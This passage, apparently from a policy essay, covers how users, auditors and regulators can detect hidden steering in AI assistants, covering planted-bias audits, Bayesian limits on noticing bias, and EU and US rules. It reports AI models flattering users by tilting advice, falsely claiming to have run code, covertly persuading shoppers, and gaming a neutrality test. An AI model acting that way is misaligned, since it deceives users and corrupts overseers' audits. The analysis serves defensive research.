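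Auditors with access to a model's weights can still find things that prompts miss. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) tests whether changing a model's internal representation of a concept changes its predictions. This method often found substantial bias where ordinary tests of inputs and outputs had found little. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) compares a fine-tuned model with its public base model to look for hidden behaviours, including a negative view of a particular person.

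Training data would be the most direct evidence of a planted bias if the bias were written in it. An auditor who found thousands of examples praising one brand would hardly need to question the model. But the training text for the Fanta model contained only number sequences.

An auditor with Grok's weights and all its training documents would not have found the instruction about Musk and Trump, because it was in the system prompt. Auditors of a product also need its prompts, filters, search rankings and routing rules, even if the law doesn't entitle them to see these.

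### From owls to a political slant

Success in finding planted preferences for owls and Fanta is weak evidence that the same methods would find a political slant. A model with a preference for Fanta mentions it repeatedly, so an auditor can find the preference by counting mentions. A slant on immigration may consist of many small choices about which facts to put first, with no single word that reveals it. Talaei and colleagues expect political framing and demographic stereotypes to be more spread out than their planted preferences, and have not yet tested their method on them.

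Planted biases may also be unrealistically easy to find. Researchers usually add them through short, narrow training, which leaves traces that a company's long and varied training might not. The auditors also know that there is a bias to find. A model that can recognise a test may behave differently when tested.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, show that it matters a great deal how the test model is made. They planted three biases in medical models: diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis, giving young patients aggressive treatment and giving Asian patients low doses. An AI auditor then examined 163 such models. It recovered the racial bias most often and the age bias least often. Without internal tools, its success closely tracked how often the bias came up in a model's reasoning (a correlation of 0.79), so it was mainly finding biases that were already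 visible there.

Wang and colleagues also found that careless training damages test models, leaving some unable to hold a normal conversation or explain a decision. In two older sets of test models, one common technique for reading internal activity worked better on the less damaged models, so poor test models may have made some tools look worse than they are. In the new medical models, whether the technique worked better or worse on the less damaged models depended on the bias. An auditor's score on damaged models may therefore not reliably predict its score on a working assistant.

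Some evidence suggests that the methods also work on behaviours nobody planted. An earlier large search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6 claim to have run code when it hadn't, but none that made it recommend hard drugs or lash out at users. Kane and colleagues trained the model on examples of all three behaviours. When only 5% of the trainable parameters could change, the model showed 64% of the full effect for false claims of running code and none for the other two. But falsely claiming to have run code is a distinct habit with a right and a wrong answer, so it is closer to the Fanta preference than to a slant.

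For a subtle slant, paired prompts look more promising, because they work on small effects and need no base model. The loan test gives an idea of the cost. With the same share of changed decisions and the same gap of 3.7 points, an auditor with one suspicion would need roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.142 ÷ 0.037² ≈ 810 pairs

for an 80% chance of confirming it. With 100 suspicions and the stricter threshold, it would take about 1,940 pairs for each. That is affordable for anyone with an API. The hard part is having the right suspicion among the hundred, and for that an auditor still depends on a lucky question, a leaked instruction or a user who happened to know what was missing.

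## What weak detection means for trust

Neither users nor auditors reliably find a subtle slant, so people who take an assistant's advice have to decide how far to rely on it without proof that it is impartial. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) treats this lack of proof as a normal part of trust. A complete guarantee would make trust unnecessary, but no guarantee is complete, because people still have to trust whoever enforces it.

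Trust here means a user's reliance on an assistant, and trustworthiness means whether the assistant deserves it. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill gives examples of trust that was misplaced or wrongly withheld. Professional investors trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff with billions, while some parents mistrusted the MMR vaccine and left their children exposed to measles.

Popularity is therefore weak evidence of trustworthiness. O'Neill mocks the argument that 50,000 people who buy a biscuit can't be wrong. User loyalty is no better as evidence. In experiments on real personal conflicts, Cheng (2026) found that flattering AI made people more convinced they were right and more eager to keep using the AI. Good evidence of trustworthiness is scarce because untrustworthy people have to hide what they are doing for it to work.

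O'Neill also argues that deception damages trust, not secrecy. By that standard, a company can keep its model's weights secret without wronging anyone, but a chatbot that presents a sales pitch as impartial advice deceives its users no matter how many documents the company publishes. She adds that sensible trust is specific, so a patient may trust a family doctor with a sore throat but not with a heart attack. Similarly, a user can rely on an assistant for a pasta recipe and still doubt its account of an election.

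### What it proves to notice nothing

Suppose a shopper thinks it equally likely that a chatbot is secretly promoting something and that it isn't, then uses it and notices no bias. In the bookshop experiment, Salvi and colleagues found that 14.6% of people reported bias under concealed persuasion, compared with 11.7% on the search page, where the sponsored books merely came first. If we treat 11.7% as the false-alarm rate, Bayes' rule gives

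chance of steering after noticing nothing = (0.854 × 0.5) ÷ (0.854 × 0.5 + 0.883 × 0.5) ≈ 49%

The shopper has learned almost nothing. The 11.7% is an imperfect stand-in for a false-alarm rate, because the search page also promoted books and had no chatbot, but the result hardly depends on it. Even with no false alarms, the chance of steering would still be 46%.

Long experience with an assistant is weaker evidence that it can be trusted than it seems. At these rates, a user would need 66 sessions without noticing any steering to bring the chance that the assistant is steering down from 50% to 10%, and only if each session were an independent test. The sessions probably aren't independent, because a shopper who misses faint praise of the other books once will probably miss it again.

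Noticing no bias is stronger evidence against steering when any steering would be crude. With the partisan chatbots, about 54% of users reported bias and about 15% raised a false alarm. At those rates, noticing nothing would lower a 50% chance of steering to 35%.

### Relying on personal vigilance

Users can still try to watch more closely for steering, which is free and requires no one's permission. This works against blatant steering, such as when xAI's Grok answered a question about baseball with a conspiracy theory. It also works well for people who know the subject.

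Trying harder to detect steering may make people more suspicious without making them more accurate. The d′ for concealed persuasion in the bookshop was about 0.2. At that level, shoppers wary enough to catch 48% of the steered chatbots would also accuse 40% of the honest ones.

Checking particular claims is a better use of effort than watching for a suspicious tone. O'Neill argues that people place trust well when they can trace a claim to a source and test it. For instance, a shopper could read the publisher's description of a book the chatbot passed over, which would also counter the technique most closely associated with sales. Checking works less well for omissions because there is no claim to trace.

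### Discounting a known tilt

Users who know which way an assistant leans might correct for it. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, use a mathematical model to examine how well this can work. In their model, the AI knows more than the user about a fact relevant to the user's decision. Its objective includes both accuracy and how well off the user feels, so it has an incentive to tilt its advice toward what the user would like to believe.

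Suppose a policy has an even chance of working, and the AI has access to the correct answer. When the user supports the policy, the AI answers "it works" every time that is true and in 60% of the cases where the policy fails. Supporters therefore hear "it works" 80% of the time.

Sophisticated supporters know about this habit, so when they hear "it works", they put the chance that the policy works at 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5%. When they hear "it fails", they believe it. Their beliefs are right on average, so the AI hasn't misled them politically. But they still lose information, because the AI says "it works" both when the policy works and in many cases when it fails. If they go by the message, they judge the policy correctly 70% of the time, compared with 100% with an honest AI.

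Naive supporters take the message at face value, and their average belief that the policy works rises to 80%. If the AI slants its message the other way for opponents, the average belief among naive opponents ends up at 20%. Egorov and Sonin predict this polarisation over a single fact when users underestimate the AI's incentive to please.

The same paper also finds that better-informed users get more informative and less tilted advice, so the people who most need help get the worst advice. Greater sophistication can help users interpret the AI's messages but also make those messages worse. The distortion matters most when people's political preferences and their beliefs about the facts point in different directions, which is the opposite of what the usual worry about echo chambers suggests.

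The AI in this model tries to please users, whereas a deliberately steered assistant serves someone else's aim. In both cases, users cannot recover facts that never affected the answer. Correcting for a hidden aim is even harder than correcting for flattery, because users can guess that a flatterer will agree with them but may not know which way a steered answer is slanted.

Egorov and Sonin also suggest a practical test. An auditor can separately vary what a user claims to want and claims to believe, and work out from the replies how strongly the AI's advice depends on the facts. The auditor doesn't need to change the facts.

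### Distrusting every contested answer

People who ignore everything an assistant says about politics, or about products it might be selling, can't be misled by those answers. This is the safest policy for anyone who has another good source of information, and it doesn't require them to detect steering.

It also throws away every accurate answer. Let p be the chance that an answer is steered. Relying on the answer is worthwhile as long as

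p × harm from a steered answer < (1 − p) × benefit from an honest one

If a steered answer does three times as much harm as an honest one does good, trusting an answer breaks even when the chance that it is steered, p, is 25%. For a question about Tiananmen Square asked of a Chinese chat service, p is probably higher than that. For most questions about tax forms, it is well below. Nobody has good estimates of p for the questions in between, so the formula mainly shows why the same degree of distrust can't suit every question.

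The accusations of party bias that DiGiuseppe and Robison tested show the harm in misjudging an adviser, since they left people more attached to beliefs that most economists reject. Even an adviser with an obvious fault may be worth hearing. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) randomly assigned people to make decisions with no chatbot, an ordinary one or one instructed to flatter. The ordinary chatbot agreed with people more than it disagreed in all 30 decision tasks, yet choices were significantly less polarised in ten tasks and more polarised in only one. At the 10% significance level used, chance alone would produce one or two results in each direction. Something in the agreeable advice evidently moderated people's views, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a tilted adviser always makes naive users more extreme.

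Many people who express general distrust may not act on it. O'Neill points out that people tell pollsters they don't trust an industry but keep buying its products. Similarly, someone who says all chatbots lie but still takes their advice gains no protection from that distrust.

### Asking several assistants

Users who ask more than one assistant keep the benefits of advice and gain some of the comparison they were missing. This works best when the companies behind the assistants answer to different governments and advertisers. A user who asks both Qwen and Claude who leads China, and gets an error message from one of them, will quickly learn from the other that the answer is known.

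The protection depends on the assistants failing independently. Suppose each of three assistants has a 30% chance of leaving out an important fact. If the omissions are independent, all three will leave it out only 2.7% of the time. But if 20 of those 30 percentage points come from a shared gap in their training text, the chance that all three leave it out rises to about 20%, and adding a fourth assistant would barely lower it. O'Neill similarly points out that buying extra copies of a newspaper adds nothing to the credibility of a story.

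AI assistants can share the same gaps without any agreement between the companies that make them. Free Systems' *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*, an article based on an experiment in Japan, describes how news organisations increasingly block the programs that collect text for AI, while some campaign websites stay open. Models then take in the campaigns' claims as if they were neutral information, with less of the journalism that would challenge them. So when three assistants repeat the same claim, they may all have got it from the candidate.

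Shared incentives have the same effect. Chinese companies all need approval from the same state, and several shopping assistants may earn commission from the same brands. Products with different names may also run on the same model.

Disagreement between assistants can also mislead users. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that in academic tests with political questionnaires, the answers depend more on the prompt than on the model. Users who compare assistants should therefore paste exactly the same question into a new conversation with each one. Even then, a difference shows only that at least one answer is incomplete or wrong, not which one.

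### Relying on outside checks and penalties

An outside audit doesn't depend on users noticing the steering. Suppose an assistant has a 50% chance of being steered, and an audit catches 60% of steered assistants and wrongly accuses 5% of honest ones. A clean result then lowers the chance of steering to 30%. If the audit catches 90% instead, the chance falls to just under 10%. These rates are invented, since AuditBench has no false-alarm rate, but they show that a decent audit could justify much more trust than a user's impression that all is well.

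Penalties can deter companies from steering answers even when an audit finds nothing. Leaving aside reputational damage, a company gains from steering only if the profit exceeds the chance of exposure multiplied by the penalty. A large fine can therefore partly make up for weak detection, but not when the chance of exposure is near zero.

The main objection to relying on checkers is that someone has to check them too. O'Neill describes how performance targets in public services distort the work they measure, as when schools choose easier exams to improve their results. A company whose sales depend on an even-handedness score might likewise train its model to score well on the test rather than to be even-handed. The authority in charge of the test may also want the answers steered, as with China's approval test for chatbots.

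Still, audits can catch a slant that no user suspects from the answers, and users can benefit from them without giving up accurate advice. Audits would deserve the most weight if users could verify who did them, what the auditors had access to and what they found.

### When a company's silence means something

If a company says nothing about how it shapes its model, users have more reason to worry when an honest company could easily prove its honesty.

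In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, working separately, showed how buyers can infer poor quality from a seller's silence. Suppose assistants have a slant between 0 and 100, with every level equally common, and any company can prove its level for free. Users who know nothing about a silent company assume the average, 50. Every company below 50 then has a reason to prove its level, and once they do, the average among the silent companies rises to 75. Companies between 50 and 75 then gain by disclosing too, and so on, until all but the most slanted have disclosed voluntarily.

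The result changes if proof is expensive. If proof costs a company as much as it would lose if users thought it 20 points more slanted, only companies with a slant below 60 will pay for it. The rest range from 60 to 100 and average 80, so silence is still a bad sign. If the cost is equivalent to 50 points or more, honest and dishonest companies all stay silent, and users learn nothing from their silence.

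A company with a harmless system prompt can show this fairly easily by posting the prompt online, as xAI did after the South Africa incident, so a refusal to publish is mildly suspicious. It isn't conclusive, since the company may fear that rivals will copy the text or that users will look for ways around its safety rules. Companies currently have no easy way to prove that they didn't introduce a slant in training, so readers can infer little from their silence about it.

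A promise alone doesn't solve this problem, because a dishonest company can make it as easily as an honest one. OpenAI's commitment not to use system messages to compromise objectivity in its own products is more informative if outsiders have a good chance of catching a breach. The theory also assumes that users are suspicious of silence, but many people may not think about what a company hasn't said.

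### What each remedy makes checkable

| Remedy | What outsiders can check | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Published system prompt | Whether the standing instructions contain a hidden aim | Training, filters and any difference from the prompt in use |
| Published behaviour specification | Whether an answer breaks the company's own rules | Whether anyone intended the breach |
| Notice of a refusal or model switch | Which answers the system withheld or passed to another model | A slant in the answers it does give |
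| Advert label | Which products or passages somebody paid for | Payment that influences the unlabelled text |
| Independent audit | How the product behaves across thousands of questions | Biases nobody tested for, and later changes |
| Researcher access | Whether other teams get the same results | Whatever the company leaves out of the access |

Publishing system prompts is worthwhile because they influence a model's answers so much. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* cites a finding by Bućan and colleagues that when a system prompt gives a model a persona, the persona rather than the underlying model determines the political answers.

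When a company publishes its prompt, outsiders need a way to confirm that the live system uses it. The company could let an auditor compare the two at random, unannounced times. These checks would have caught a change like Grok's only if one took place during the few hours it lasted, so the company would also have to keep a dated record of every change.

For their length, notices help users the most, because they reveal refusals that users might otherwise miss. A notice saying "A different model answered this message" would have spared ChatGPT subscribers weeks of argument. Such notices can weaken a security measure, as Anthropic argued about Fable 5, but a short notice doesn't have to explain what triggered it. Auditors can send requests that should trigger a notice to check whether a company keeps its promise to show them.

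A behaviour specification works best when its rules are concrete. Anyone can check whether an assistant says when it is declining a request, but two readers may disagree about whether an answer is "objective".

The bookshop labels had little effect on what people bought, so Salvi and colleagues suggest stronger measures. These are requiring companies to separate the part of the system that recommends products from its commercial aims, auditing system prompts and behaviour independently, and limiting the persuasive techniques that shopping assistants may use. Separation looks the most promising because an auditor could verify that the recommending model never receives the list of sponsors, whereas a limit on techniques would require someone to decide when a lukewarm description of a book becomes illegal.

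Audits also miss things. Academic audits, like AI Watchman's regular tests, record a refusal only when the model explicitly declines, which is rare, according to *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*. Giving several independent research teams access would help, particularly if they could choose their own questions and publish without the company's approval.

### What European law requires

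The European Union's AI Act already requires disclosure, but most of the required disclosure wouldn't expose steering. Since 2 August 2026, chatbots have had to tell users that they are dealing with an AI, and AI-generated content has had to carry machine-readable marks, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission's guidelines on these duties, announced in *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026), concern whether people are talking to an AI and whether AI made or altered what they see. The bookshop chatbot would have met the first duty by saying it was a chatbot, even while it was secretly selling.

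The Act's ban on harmful manipulation comes closer. Guidance from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, lists four conditions that must all hold:

1. Someone markets an AI system, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The aim or the effect is to materially distort people's behaviour.
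4. The system causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the ban applies even if nobody intended to manipulate. This helps because intent is the hardest thing to establish from a chatbot's answers. The hard part is then showing that the fourth condition, significant harm, is met. The assistant that led physicians to harmful decisions would probably meet it if someone used it on real patients. The bookshop probably wouldn't, because the sponsored books were as good as the others. A chatbot that moves a voter slightly to the right on zoning would be even harder to judge, because it is unclear what significant harm the voter would suffer.

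Other parts of EU law may fill some of the gap. Consumer law restricts hidden advertising, so a real shop that ran the concealed version could be liable even without proof of serious harm. The AI Act's list of high-risk systems also includes those intended to influence elections, but the rules for that list have been postponed until December 2027 (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). In the meantime, providers of the most advanced general-purpose models have to address the risk of harmful manipulation.

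The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains that the European Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, get access to general-purpose models to evaluate them, order corrections and fine their providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the same ceiling for breaches of the transparency rules. The Act sets a higher ceiling for banned manipulation, €35 million or 7%. Under the 3% ceiling, a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. If the chance of exposure is 10%, the expected fine is at most €30 million, and a successful advertising business could earn far more than that.

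The AI Office supervises only chatbots whose provider also made the underlying model, such as ChatGPT, and those built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities handle most of the rest, which would usually include a small shop's assistant that runs on someone else's model. The European Commission acknowledges that enforcement depends on member states giving these authorities enough resources.

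The Office has also opened separate channels for complaints and whistleblowers. The whistleblower channel may matter more for hidden steering, because users can complain only about what they notice, while an employee may have seen the instruction to steer answers.

### What American rules require

The most direct US rule on slanted models covers government purchases. President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed in July 2025, requires agencies to buy only language models that meet principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Under these principles, developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write the principles into their contracts and gave them until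 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies.

That wording is close to the definition of deliberate steering, since it covers slants that are both intended and undisclosed. Under the order, a vendor can also comply by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or evaluations, and officials should avoid demanding model weights where practicable. An agency can therefore check a vendor's instructions fairly easily, but would have more trouble finding a slant that came from training. If an agency cancels a contract because the vendor broke the rules, the vendor must pay for removing the system.

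The order is weaker on what neutrality means. It names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of dogma to keep out of models, so the government customer judging whether a model is neutral has already taken a side on a disputed question. A vendor hoping to keep its contracts might steer its model toward the administration's views and call the result balanced. An auditor could test for this with paired prompts, such as requests for equally strong arguments for and against a diversity programme, but someone would still have to decide what counts as a fair answer to an open question.

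The order gives ordinary users no rights, and vendors can submit their documents to an agency without publishing them. Consumers do have the Federal Trade Commission's policy against disguised adverts, which Xu and colleagues cite. Under that policy, a shop couldn't defend secretly promoting a book by showing that the book was good. The policy doesn't help someone whose assistant leaves a massacre out of a history lesson, because the omission isn't an advert.
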